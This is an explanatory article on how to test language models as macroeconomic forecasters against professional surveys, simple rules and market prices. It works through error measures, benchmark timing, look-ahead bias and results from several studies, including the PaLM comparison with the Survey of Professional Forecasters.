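# Testing language models as macroeconomic forecasters against professional forecasts

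## Macroeconomic forecasts, language models and what a test must show

Macroeconomic forecasts are numerical predictions about a whole economy, such as its inflation, unemployment, interest rates and output growth. Central banks use them to set policy, and governments, firms and investors use them to plan. Professional economists produce most of them, using statistical models and a good deal of judgment. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce them.

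Published results disagree. *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024) found that Google's PaLM model forecast US inflation between 2019 and 2023 more accurately than the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts before the data came out and judged them "largely inaccurate and stale". *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with web search and found that the best were about as accurate as the consensus (the median forecast of a panel of economists). The three studies used different models, but much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how they tested them.

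### The figures and when they appear

Consumer price inflation gets the most attention in this literature. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the Consumer Price Index (CPI) from prices gathered at about 22,000 shops and service establishments and 6,000 housing units, weighted by what urban households spend (*Consumer Price Index News Release*, 2026). It publishes the index around the middle of the following month. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, defines its 2 percent inflation target by a different index, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which comes out a couple of weeks after the CPI.

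The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. It comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and the Bureau publishes it to one decimal place, usually on the first Friday of the next month. Gross domestic product (GDP), the broadest measure of output, is reported quarterly, and its first estimate appears about a month after the quarter ends.

The Federal Reserve sets its policy rate itself, at scheduled meetings; EconoTimes' *U.S. November Jobs Report Expected to Show 90,000 Gain Before Fed Meeting* (2026) gives December 8 and 9 as the dates of the next one. Treasury yields, the rates at which investors lend to the US government, come from daily trading, so they are known without waiting for a statistical agency. Some studies instead forecast the gap between two yields. *LGB+* (2026), a comparison of forecasting methods, uses the term spread, which is the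 10-year yield minus the 3-month yield.

A nowcast is an estimate for the current or just-ended period, made before the official figure is released. On December 5, 2026, for example, an estimate of November inflation was still a nowcast, because the November figure was not due until December 10, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Schedule of Releases for the Consumer Price Index*. The forecast origin is the date on which a forecast is made, and the horizon is the time from that date to the period being forecast. Alam and colleagues count horizons in months, from 0 (the nowcast) to 12. In response to their first query, on May 13, 2024, ChatGPT put inflation at 2.9 percent for that month (horizon 0) and 2.3 percent for May 2025 (horizon 12).

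### Measuring the error

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Morningstar's *Unemployment Rate Seen Holding at 4.1%* (2026) reported a median forecast of 4.1 percent for November from a Wall Street Journal survey. Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) gave the actual rate as 4.0 percent, so the error was −0.1 percentage points. The same jobs report showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected a gain of more than 90,000. The unemployment error was the smallest nonzero error possible at one decimal place, while the jobs error was very large. The two can't sensibly be added together because they are in different units.

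To judge a forecaster over many dates, economists usually square each error and take the average. This is the mean squared error:

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out, and it makes large misses count for much more than small ones. The square root of the MSE, the RMSE, brings the figure back into percentage points. Dividing the model's MSE by the benchmark's gives the relative MSE, and a value above 1 means that the model did worse. Here is an invented example with three months of inflation:

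| Month | Actual | Benchmark forecast | Squared error | Model forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

The benchmark's MSE is 0.06 / 3 = 0.02 and the model's is 0.21 / 3 = 0.07, so the relative MSE is 3.5. The RMSEs are about 0.14 and 0.26 points. Without month 3, the relative MSE would be 1, so the whole difference comes from that month.

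Relative MSE is more useful than raw MSE because some periods are easier to forecast than others. In the study by Alam and colleagues, the MSE of ChatGPT's nowcasts fell from 0.217 over January 2019 to April 2023, when inflation swung widely, to 0.080 over the calmer months from May 2024 to June 2025. The MSE of the benchmark, a daily statistical nowcast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, fell by a larger proportion, so ChatGPT's relative MSE rose from 2.2 to 7.3. Some papers report relative RMSE instead, which has to be squared before it can be compared with relative MSE. A relative RMSE of 0.9, for example, is the same result as a relative MSE of 0.81.

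### Why the definition of the variable matters

Most of these studies test forecasts of year-over-year inflation, the change in prices since the same month a year earlier, which compounds twelve monthly changes. Once the previous month's CPI is out, a forecaster nowcasting the current month knows eleven of those changes and has to estimate only the twelfth.

Forecasters could calculate most of the year-over-year inflation rate for February 2026 before the Bureau released that month's index. The index stood at 319.082 in February 2025, 325.252 in January 2026 and 326.785 in February 2026, so the annual rate for February was 326.785 / 319.082 − 1, or 2.4 percent. Prices in January were already 1.9 percent above their February 2025 level, which left only half a point to forecast. A forecaster who misjudged February's monthly price rise by 0.2 points, a large mistake for one month, would still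 have missed the annual rate by only about 0.2 points. Someone who repeated January's annual rate would have been exactly right, because that was also 2.4 percent.

Twelve months ahead, all twelve monthly changes are unknown. If the monthly errors were independent and of equal size on average, the MSE would be about twelve times as large as with one unknown month. Real errors often run in the same direction for a long time, which raises the MSE further. In the data of Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, the SPF's MSE was 0.29 for the current quarter and 13.79 four quarters ahead, which correspond to RMSEs of about 0.5 and 3.7 points. An error of half a point was typical of a nowcast in that sample but would have been unusually small for a forecast a year ahead.

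Nowcasts also vary in difficulty. In the first days of a month, the previous month's CPI has not yet been published, so two monthly changes are unknown instead of one. Alam and colleagues average all the answers collected during a month, which mixes easier and harder questions.

Researchers also have to specify whether they want seasonally adjusted figures, which exclude price movements that recur at the same time every year. The Bureau's headline annual rate is unadjusted, but Alam and colleagues and Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici both asked for the adjusted rate. Occasionally there is no official figure to score forecasts against. Cameron (2026) noted in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that the October 2026 CPI had no annual rate because a government shutdown had interrupted price collection a year earlier.

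### How a language model produces a number

*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) formally defines a language model as a mapping from input text to output text, determined by the text it was trained on. In training, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. The model answers a question by extending the question's text piece by piece, and it produces a forecast of "2.9%" in the same way as any other phrase. This means that no one has to write down an equation for inflation, but also that it is hard to extract one from the model afterwards.

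A model's training cut-off is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. This date is often vague. For GPT-4 Turbo, the ChatGPT model that Alam and colleagues tested, OpenAI gave the cut-off as April 2023 in its announcement and December 2023 in its documentation.

The prompt is the text given to the model. In theirs, Alam and colleagues stated a current date and asked for a single best estimate of inflation for that month and each of the next twelve, with sources. The answers listed plausible sources, such as official statistics and International Monetary Fund forecasts, but the researchers found no significant correlation between the sources listed and the numbers given. The model generates the list as part of its answer, so the list is poor evidence of where a forecast came from. Researchers can also include data in the prompt, as in *Who Saw It Coming?*, where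 each prompt contained the economic series available on the forecast date.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely continuation. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici left PaLM at its default of 0.7, collected 509 answers for each forecast date and horizon, and averaged them. PaLM's MSE was about 0.53 times the SPF's at the default setting, but about 1.02 times the SPF's at temperature zero.

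When a model can search the web, its training cut-off no longer limits the information it can use in a forecast. Zhao and colleagues prompted their models every hour to search for official releases, market moves and expert forecasts, and to return a number for each variable. They kept running OpenAI's GPT-5 for five days after three of the releases, and within a day its "forecasts" had jumped to the published figures. A model with unrestricted search can therefore be tested on forecasting only before the figures are published.

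### Three kinds of model that share a name

Everything so far concerns prompted language models, which take a question in words and return a forecast in words. Two other kinds of model are often grouped with them.

In one of them, the language model only labels text, and a statistical procedure makes the forecast. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) follows a design by the economist Leland Bybee. A small open model from Google labels Wall Street Journal articles one at a time as pointing to an increase, a decrease or no clear change in a variable such as GDP or the Treasury bill rate. The average of the labels is the forecast. Because this average is a balance of increases and decreases, not a percentage, the study reports its correlation with survey forecasts. A high correlation shows that the method's output moves with professional forecasts, which may themselves be wrong. More elaborate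 versions of this approach put a text score like this into a regression alongside ordinary economic data.

The other kind, time-series foundation models, borrows the architecture of language models but trains on numbers instead of words. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes the training data as "millions of heterogeneous time series". In one common design, explained in *MACROCAST* (2026), the software sorts every value into one of a fixed set of bins, treats the bins as a vocabulary, and predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next word. The user supplies the past values of a series and the model predicts the values that follow, usually without further training.

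The names of these numerical models make them easy to confuse with prompted language models such as ChatGPT. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024) tested six of the numerical models. Three consistently beat a simple autoregression, a formula that predicts a series from its own past, but none consistently beat established econometric methods. Zhao and colleagues list the paper as a test of "LLM forecasts", but it contains no evidence about how well ChatGPT predicts next year's inflation rate when asked. As with prompted models, the training data can overlap with the test data. Developers had trained many of the numerical models on the same database of US economic series that the study used for testing.

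### What a fair test has to establish

Suppose a language model has a lower MSE than the professionals. Before anyone can call it the better forecaster, three things have to hold.

*The model could not have known the outcome.* Most studies use backtests, in which researchers tell a model to forecast as if from an earlier date, although its training text covers what happened next. Economists call the use of such later information leakage, or look-ahead bias. Telling the model to ignore this information may fail, and even if it keeps a memorized figure out of the answer, the later text has already shaped the parameters that produce the forecast. For this reason, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici say that their retrospective forecasts are not true out-of-sample forecasts. The cleanest remedy is a live forecast, recorded before the outcome is published. A model also works if its training text can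 be shown to end before the outcome, but this can be hard to verify, as the two dates for GPT-4 Turbo show.

*Both sides had comparable information.* SPF respondents submit their forecasts around the middle of a quarter, so a model that answers a month later has an advantage unrelated to skill. In the live test by Alam and colleagues, the model was at a disadvantage. It had no internet access and its training text ended in 2023, while the Cleveland nowcast it was compared with took in new data every day until 2025. The model's poor results are at least partly due to missing news. Adding search results to the prompt made its forecasts more variable but not reliably better. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the models may have had the advantage, because they could look up the economists' consensus before answering. Three checks found no sign of copying, but it is still easier to match a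 number that can be looked up.

*The difference must be larger than chance would produce.* Language models can easily generate many forecasts, which can obscure how few outcomes the forecasts are tested against. PaLM's 509 answers per date measure the randomness of its output but add no new inflation figures. Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,423 hourly bets on GPT-5's forecasts of GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, and one GDP release settled them all. The choice of period also matters. In *LGB+*, most statistical models that did well before the Covid pandemic did poorly after it, and vice versa. PaLM was more accurate than the SPF overall, but the SPF was more accurate in 2019 and in the small part of 2023 that the data cover. The yearly figures imply that about three quarters of PaLM's total advantage came from forecasts made in the four survey rounds of 2021, when inflation was starting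 to rise sharply.

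## The professional forecasts and simple models used as benchmarks

A relative MSE depends as much on the benchmark's errors as on the model's. For example, PaLM's advantage over the SPF came mostly from 2021, when professional forecasters did unusually badly. To interpret such a result, it helps to know what information was available to the forecasters when they answered, and whether a much simpler rule would have done as well.

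### Who makes the forecasts, and when

The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* began in 1968 and is the oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts in the United States. Its panel includes academic and private-sector economists, and had 32 members in the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). They forecast the current quarter and each of the next four. The questions cover CPI inflation, unemployment, real GDP, and the rates on three-month Treasury bills and ten-year Treasury bonds. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the mean, the median and every individual answer, identifying each economist by number instead of name. Most studies use the median.

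Authors count the SPF's horizons differently. *Predicting Inflation* (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2018) counts the current quarter as a horizon of one quarter, so its five-quarter forecast is what others call a four-quarter-ahead forecast.

According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, panelists receive the questionnaire on the day of the first GDP estimate for the previous quarter, normally near the end of the current quarter's first month. They have about 10 days to reply, and the results come out about three days after the deadline. The deadline therefore falls early in February, May, August and November, usually a few days before the previous month's CPI is released, so an SPF forecaster answering in early May knows March's CPI but not April's.

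The European Central Bank runs a similar survey for the euro area, the ECB SPF, early in the first month of each quarter. Its inflation and growth questions include horizons one and two years beyond the latest published figure, and the ECB reports the mean of the answers. Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a commercial newsletter, polls about 50 business economists in the first days of every month and also reports a mean. Bloomberg polls economists before each data release and lets them change their answers until shortly beforehand. The figure that "economists expected" in a news report is often the median of a poll like this.

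Federal Reserve staff write a forecast before each of the eight scheduled policy meetings a year. Researchers often treat these forecasts as the best available, but the Fed keeps them confidential for about five years, so outsiders can't use them in a live test.

Three regional Federal Reserve banks publish nowcasts. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow estimates the components of GDP by formula and adds them up without any subjective adjustment. The Atlanta Fed updates it after each major data release. The Cleveland Fed updates its inflation nowcast every business day, using past inflation and the prices of oil and gasoline. The Chicago Fed estimates the unemployment rate twice a month from official and private data on hiring and layoffs.

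Market prices also contain forecasts. Federal funds futures are contracts that settle on the average overnight interest rate in a given month. In an inflation swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever CPI inflation turns out to be, so the fixed rate is roughly the market's inflation forecast. The fixed rate may also include a premium that investors pay for protection against inflation.

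On Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, a contract might pay one dollar if CPI inflation exceeds a certain level. Its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to that event, and the prices of contracts at different levels together give a probability distribution. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* that forecasts taken from these prices were more accurate than the Bloomberg consensus for headline CPI and about as accurate for unemployment. Kalshi's prices also move until the last moment, which gives them an advantage over any survey with an earlier deadline.

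### What a few days are worth

The SPF's inflation question compares the average price level in one quarter with the average in the quarter before. For the second quarter, this works out approximately as

inflation ≈ ⅓ February + ⅔ March + April + ⅔ May + ⅓ June

where each month stands for that month's percentage rise in prices. April counts in full because a price rise in April lifts all three months of the second quarter and none of the first. A rise in June lifts only one month out of three.

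In early May, the panelists know the figures for February and March and have to guess the other three. Suppose that their errors for the three months are independent and have the same variance, v. The expected squared error is then

(1 + 4/9 + 1/9) v = 14v/9

An equally skilled forecaster who waits a few days for April's CPI no longer has to guess the largest term, so the expected squared error falls to 5v/9 and the relative MSE is 5/14, or about 0.36. After May's CPI is released in June, the relative MSE is 1/14, or about 0.07. This gap in accuracy comes entirely from having one or two more CPI releases. In practice the gap is smaller, because a good forecaster in early May already knows what happened to gasoline prices in April, but it is still large enough to make the later forecaster look more skilled.

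The problem is worse when researchers compare a model with the most recently published survey. The Philadelphia Fed reported that the SPF median for fourth-quarter growth rose from an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the second-quarter survey of 2026 to 2.3 percent in the third-quarter survey. A researcher who asked a model for a forecast at the start of August could have compared it only with the older median, and the model could have looked better just by using three months of news that the forecasters didn't have.

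Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π**, took more care than most in comparing an inflation model with the SPF over the next twelve months. He converted the quarterly survey forecasts to a twelve-month window, weighting each quarter by the number of its months inside the window. He ended the model's data in the first month of each survey quarter, reasoning that the panelists knew the data up to that month. But going by the usual release dates, they mostly did not yet have that month's CPI, so the model probably had one extra inflation figure. One extra figure can't explain differences as large as the paper's in a twelve-month forecast, but it could decide the result in a nowcast.

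Statistical models can get an unfair advantage of this kind even when no one queries them late, because a database lists a figure under the quarter it describes rather than the date it was released. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe shifted 37 slowly released series by one quarter so that the models could not use figures before they were released.

### Why the median beats most of the panel

For any single outcome, the panel's median forecast ties or beats at least half of the individual forecasts. If inflation turns out higher than the median, everyone who forecast the median or less was at least as far off as the median, and those people make up at least half of the panel. The same argument works in reverse if inflation turns out lower.

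The panelists whom the median forecast beats change from one outcome to the next. An economist who was closer than the median in one quarter is often further away in the next, so few panelists stay ahead over a long period. Those few are also hard to identify in advance because SPF members take part for only about six years on average and skip some surveys in that time, as Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir point out.

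The size of the gain depends on how much the forecasters' errors have in common. Write each forecaster's error as a shared part plus an individual part. The shared part comes from events that no one saw coming, such as a war that raises oil prices, and from beliefs that the whole profession got wrong. The individual part comes from one person's own model and judgment. Let S be the variance of the shared part and D the variance of the individual part. If the individual parts are independent and average out to zero, then for a panel of N forecasters

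MSE of one member = S + D

MSE of the panel mean = S + D/N

With 32 forecasters and S = D = 0.5, one member's MSE is 1.00 and the panel's is about 0.52. (The median also gives about 0.52 if errors are normally distributed.) Combining the forecasts removes nearly all of the individual error but none of the shared error, so adding more economists to the panel would barely help.

Researchers who test language models often average many answers to the same prompt, which looks like the same procedure. But the answers come from one model, with one set of parameters, and its misjudgments appear in all of them. Only the randomness of the sampling averages out. If the model's individual error D consists of a fixed misjudgment, with variance B, and sampling noise, with variance V, then

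MSE of one answer = S + B + V

MSE of the mean of K answers = S + B + V/K

If the model is exactly as good as a typical panelist, with B = 0.3 and V = 0.2, then averaging 509 answers, the number that Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici collected for each date and horizon, lowers its MSE from 1.00 to 0.80. The panel's average forecast has an MSE of 0.52, so the model's relative MSE is about 1.55, and it has to be much better than a typical panelist to match the consensus.

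This comparison may be unfair to the model. A language model is trained on forecasts by many different economists, so its answer may already be close to an average of their views, with a small B. Averaging over several models from different companies should also help, to the extent that their errors differ. Much of their training text is probably the same, so how much they differ would have to be measured.

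Combining forecasts helps most when they come from different methods. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* (2016) compared the Czech National Bank's nowcasts for 2005 to 2012 with those of a dynamic factor model, which condenses many monthly indicators into a few common movements. The two were about equally accurate, but their combination was more accurate than either alone, so a model can be useful to forecasters even if it is no more accurate than they are.

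### Rules that need no economist

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, proposed a simple rule that inflation over the next year will be the same as inflation over the past year. They tested it over about 15 years and found that neither models that predict inflation from unemployment nor the forecasts of Federal Reserve staff were more accurate.

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, helped to explain this. They found that quarterly inflation is well described by a process whose best forecast is a weighted average of past inflation:

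forecast = (1 − θ)(π₀ + θπ₁ + θ²π₂ + …)

Here π₀ is inflation in the latest quarter, π₁ is inflation in the quarter before, and so on. Their estimate of θ rose from about 0.3 in the period before 1984 to about 0.65 afterwards, so the weight on the latest quarter, 1 − θ, fell from about 0.7 to about 0.35. In the later period most of a quarter's movement in inflation was temporary, so it made sense to average over a longer stretch of the past, as Atkeson and Ohanian's rule does. Stock and Watson's full model, UC-SV, splits inflation into a lasting trend and temporary noise and lets the volatility of each vary over time, so the weights adjust automatically.

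Surveys did better than this in some later comparisons. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, compared surveys with time-series models, models of unemployment and output, and models of bond yields. The surveys were the most accurate, and combining them with the other methods improved accuracy little. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, ran a larger comparison and also found that judgmental forecasts ranked at or near the top, but a very simple method was nearly as accurate. It starts from a good estimate of current inflation, ends at the long-run rate that forecasters expect, and closes about half of the remaining gap each quarter.

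If that recipe works, professional forecasters' skill is mostly in knowing where inflation is now and where it will settle. This fits well with results from Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, who compared the SPF median with two no-change rules for US inflation from the third quarter of 1995 to the first quarter of 2010. One rule repeated the latest quarter's inflation rate, and the other took the median of the latest 20 quarters. Both used only figures available when the SPF panel answered. The errors below are mean absolute errors, in percentage points at an annual rate.

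| Forecast | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF median | 0.89 | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Median of the latest 20 quarters | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Latest quarter repeated | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.03 |

The professionals were far more accurate than either rule in the current quarter. From one quarter ahead onwards, they were only as accurate as the median of the latest 20 quarters, but they still easily beat the other rule, which the Philadelphia Fed uses as its standard no-change benchmark. The same panel can therefore look skilled or unskilled at these horizons, depending on which kind of "no change" a researcher picks.

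The result also depends on the period. Between 1995 and 2010 inflation mostly moved around a stable average, which suits a rule that forecasts the median of the past five years. The same rule would have done badly in 2021, when inflation rose far above its range over the previous five years.

### The 2021 miss

The SPF panel had the same problem. In the first quarter of 2021, its median forecast for average inflation over the next twelve months was 2.2 percent, and actual inflation was 7.3 percent, according to Montes-Galdón. In the third quarter, the panel expected 2.8 percent, and actual inflation was 8.1 percent. Over the six surveys from the start of 2021 to the middle of 2022, the forecasts were too low by an average of 3.9 percentage points, with an RMSE of 4.29.

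The panel then did very well on the way down, with an RMSE of 0.51 over the next six surveys. About 99 percent of its total squared error over the three years came from the first six surveys.

Atkeson and Ohanian's rule would have done even worse at first. Inflation over the twelve months to December 2020 was 1.3 percent, so the rule's forecast for 2021 was also 1.3 percent. Montes-Galdón's own model did much better while inflation was rising. It is a neural network that estimates the persistent part of inflation from 122 economic indicators. Its two versions forecast 3.8 and 3.9 percent in the first quarter of 2021, and 7.5 and 6.8 percent in the third. But when inflation began to fall, the model's forecasts came down too slowly, and its RMSE was more than 2 points over the six surveys from that period.

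An autoregression on the past twelve monthly inflation rates, a much simpler model, did about as well overall as the neural network. Its RMSE over all twelve surveys was 2.12, compared with 2.14 and 2.25 for the two versions of the network and 3.05 for the SPF. Its MSE was about 0.48 times the SPF's, while PaLM's was about 0.53 times the SPF's over 2019 to 2023. The periods and horizons differ, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that a model with little information about the economy could halve the SPF's squared error in these years, when extrapolating recent inflation was bound to work better than expecting a return to 2 percent.

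The comparison provides limited evidence. Twelve surveys with overlapping twelve-month windows amount to only a few independent observations, all from one episode. Montes-Galdón also used revised figures, as they stood in September 2026, and designed the model knowing how the episode had ended. According to the paper, a different treatment of the last months in each sample would have made the estimated trend rise later in 2021 and stay high for longer in 2022. Such choices can bring hindsight into a test even if the model uses no future data.

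### Machine learning against the professionals

*LGB+* covers more variables and a longer period. Its main method builds a forecast in many small steps. At each step, it tries a small decision tree and a one-variable linear regression, and keeps whichever does better on held-out data. Goulet Coulombe compared this method and several others with the SPF, measuring each against a four-quarter autoregression. The study reports relative RMSEs, and the table gives their squares, the relative MSEs.

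| Variable and horizon | SPF, 2007–2019 | LGB+, 2007–2019 | SPF, after the pandemic | LGB+, after the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.74 | 0.81 | 2.53 | 1.06 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 1.14 | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.93 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 2.43 |
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 1.14 |
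| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The later period starts in early 2021 for inflation (17 quarters) and early 2022 for the other two variables (13 quarters), and ends in early 2025. The earlier period has 51 quarters.

Before the pandemic, LGB+ was far better than the SPF at forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead. Its most important predictor by far was past unemployment. New claims for unemployment benefits, which rise almost mechanically before measured unemployment does, also contributed. After the pandemic the SPF was more accurate, and its MSE at four quarters was about a tenth of LGB+'s. The statistical models had learned that certain falls in production and lending come before a recession. Those falls occurred after the interest-rate rises of 2022, but no recession followed. Of the forecasters in the study, only the SPF panel did not predict one.

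Goulet Coulombe's conclusion that the SPF holds up well across both periods except for inflation is a little generous, because its GDP forecasts one and two quarters ahead were also worse than the autoregression's after the pandemic. Some of the extreme ratios are due more to the benchmark than to the forecasters. The autoregression for unemployment broke down after the pandemic, which made it easy to beat by a wide margin.

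A test at the Czech National Bank avoids several of these problems. Its governor, Aleš Michl, presented the results at Kyoto University on November 13, 2026, in a lecture that the bank lists as *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank has compared its economists' nowcasts of quarterly GDP with those of a machine-learning model since 2023. The economists could use all of the bank's models and their own judgment. The machine-learning model was a single random forest, which averages 1,000 simple models, each fitted to a random part of the data. It ran without human intervention and had the same data as the economists on the same day. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points, and the model's was 0.22.

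This design is better than most backtests because it compares live forecasts on matched dates. But the bank can have collected only about 15 quarterly outcomes since 2023, too few to distinguish 0.21 from 0.22 or to show that the two are equal. The random forest is a statistical model trained on indicators such as electricity consumption and truck traffic, not a prompted language model.

### Interest rates are a different test

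Survey forecasts are a weaker benchmark for interest rates than for inflation, because Treasury yields already reflect what investors expect. If a rise next month were easy to foresee, investors would sell bonds today and the yield would rise now. For much of the 2010s, surveyed economists kept predicting a rise in ten-year yields that did not come, and a forecast of no change would often have been more accurate.

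"No change" has to mean the latest daily yield, not last quarter's average, which is out of date by the time anyone makes a forecast. Timing matters even more than it does for inflation. The SPF asks for the average yield over a quarter. Suppose that a quarter has 63 trading days, that the panel answers after 27 of them, and that daily changes in the yield are unpredictable. The best forecast for each of the remaining 36 days is then the current yield. A change tomorrow affects all 36 days and a change on the last day affects only one, so the expected squared error is proportional to

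1² + 2² + … + 36² = 16,206

For someone who uses the same rule ten trading days later, 26 days remain and the sum is 6,201, which gives a relative MSE of 0.38. After another ten trading days, the relative MSE falls to 0.09, even though neither forecaster has any skill at predicting yields.

For the Fed's policy rate, futures prices are the natural benchmark, and a simple calculation turns them into a forecast for a particular meeting. The next meeting ends on December 9, 2026, and a new rate would apply from the following day, for 22 of December's 31 days. As an invented example, suppose that the overnight rate is 3.60 percent and that the futures price implies an average of 3.50 percent for the month. The rate after the meeting, x, then has to satisfy

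(9 × 3.60 + 22 × x) / 31 = 3.50

which gives x = 3.46. A quarter-point cut would take the rate to 3.35. If investors consider only a cut of that size or no change, and if the price includes no risk premium, they give the cut a probability of about 56 percent.

Markets have usually priced in the Fed's decision by the day before a meeting. Diercks, Katz and Wright found that the outcome with the highest probability on Kalshi that day matched the Fed's decision every time in their sample. A language model that correctly names the decision on that day has therefore shown only that it can find the expected outcome in the news. Forecasts made several months ahead are a harder test, and a model should also have to beat the forecast implied by futures prices on the same day.

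Longer-term yields also have a market benchmark, the forward rate. If the one-year yield is 3.6 percent and the two-year yield is 3.8 percent, an investor can lock in roughly 2 × 3.8 − 3.6 = 4.0 percent for the second year. Like swap rates, forward rates include a risk premium, so they are not pure forecasts, and a forecast that yields will not change may be more accurate.

*LGB+* suggests that there is little to gain over an autoregression in forecasting the term spread. It compares seven machine-learning models with an autoregression but has no survey forecast for this variable. Even the best of the seven, chosen after the fact for each horizon and period, has an RMSE only 4 to 20 percent lower than the autoregression's.

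### A minimum set of benchmarks

Each of these variables needs more than one benchmark. A model that beats only the SPF on inflation may have done no more than the autoregression did in 2021, and a model that beats only an autoregression may still be much worse than the professionals. The table lists the minimum benchmarks a test should include. For surveys, the model's forecast origin should match the date the panelists answered, not the publication date. The other benchmarks can use exactly the information available at the model's forecast origin.

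| Variable | Simple rules | Professional forecasts | Nowcasts and market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Inflation over the past year; an autoregression | SPF median; for the next release, Bloomberg median | Cleveland Fed nowcast for the current month |
| Unemployment | Latest published rate; an autoregression | SPF median; for the next release, Bloomberg median | Chicago Fed estimate for the current month |
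| Fed policy rate | Current rate | Blue Chip or Bloomberg survey | Federal funds futures on the same day |
| Treasury yields | Latest daily yield | SPF or Blue Chip survey | Forward rates on the same day |

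## Backtests that ask a model to pretend it is an earlier date

In most backtests of language models, researchers prompt the model to make forecasts as of a specified earlier date and tell it not to use anything that happened later.

Backtests with pretend dates are faster than live comparisons. A live comparison with a quarterly survey yields four rounds a year, and a year-ahead forecast takes another year to score. With pretend dates, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici collected PaLM's forecasts for more than four years of SPF rounds by sending the prompts on a single day, June 26, 2023. But the method works only if the model follows the instruction to pretend it is an earlier date.

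### The PaLM study

The researchers prompted PaLM to assume that it was, for example, February 15, 2020, and to give its best forecast of year-over-year CPI inflation for that quarter and each of the next four. The prompt ended with an instruction not to use information unavailable on that date. It included no economic data, so PaLM's information about the economy of early 2020 had to come from its training. The researchers chose the middle of February, May, August and November to approximate the SPF deadlines. Panelists usually answer a few days earlier, before the latest CPI release, so the pretend dates may have favored PaLM slightly.

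Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici preferred PaLM to GPT-4 partly because its training text was more recent. GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, so the model could not have described the economy of 2022. This preference exposes a problem with the method, because training text recent enough to describe the economy at every forecast origin also contains nearly all of the outcomes.

The study covers 17 survey rounds, from the first quarter of 2019 to the first quarter of 2023, with five horizons each. Inflation data ended with the first quarter of 2023, so 10 of the 85 forecasts had no outcome yet, leaving 75. The table gives the study's MSEs for the mean forecasts. Multiplying each MSE by the number of forecasts gives the total squared error, and the fifth column shows how much larger the SPF's total was than PaLM's at the default temperature.

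| Forecasts made in | Number scored | SPF MSE | PaLM MSE | SPF total minus PaLM total | PaLM MSE at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 | −2.0 | 0.52 |
| 2020 | 20 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 19.8 | 4.83 |
| 2021 | 20 | 14.97 | 7.21 | 155.2 | 15.77 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 31.6 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −3.0 | 2.99 |
| All | 75 | 5.70 | 3.02 | 201.7 | 5.80 |

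Forecasts made in 2021 account for about 155 of the total gap of about 202, or 77 percent. PaLM stays ahead without them, though its relative MSE rises from 0.53 to 0.64. But the forecasts made in 2020 extend to the end of 2021, and those made in 2022 cover the rest of the same surge, so the evidence still comes mostly from one episode.

PaLM's advantage also came from the longer horizons. For the current quarter, the SPF was slightly better, with an MSE of 0.29 against PaLM's 0.39. PaLM was better at every horizon from one quarter ahead (0.76 against 1.84) to four quarters ahead (7.87 against 13.79). Forecasts three and four quarters ahead account for about 73 percent of the total gap.

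The large reversal in 2023 comes from a single forecast, the nowcast for the first quarter. PaLM missed by about 1.7 percentage points and the SPF by about 0.1.

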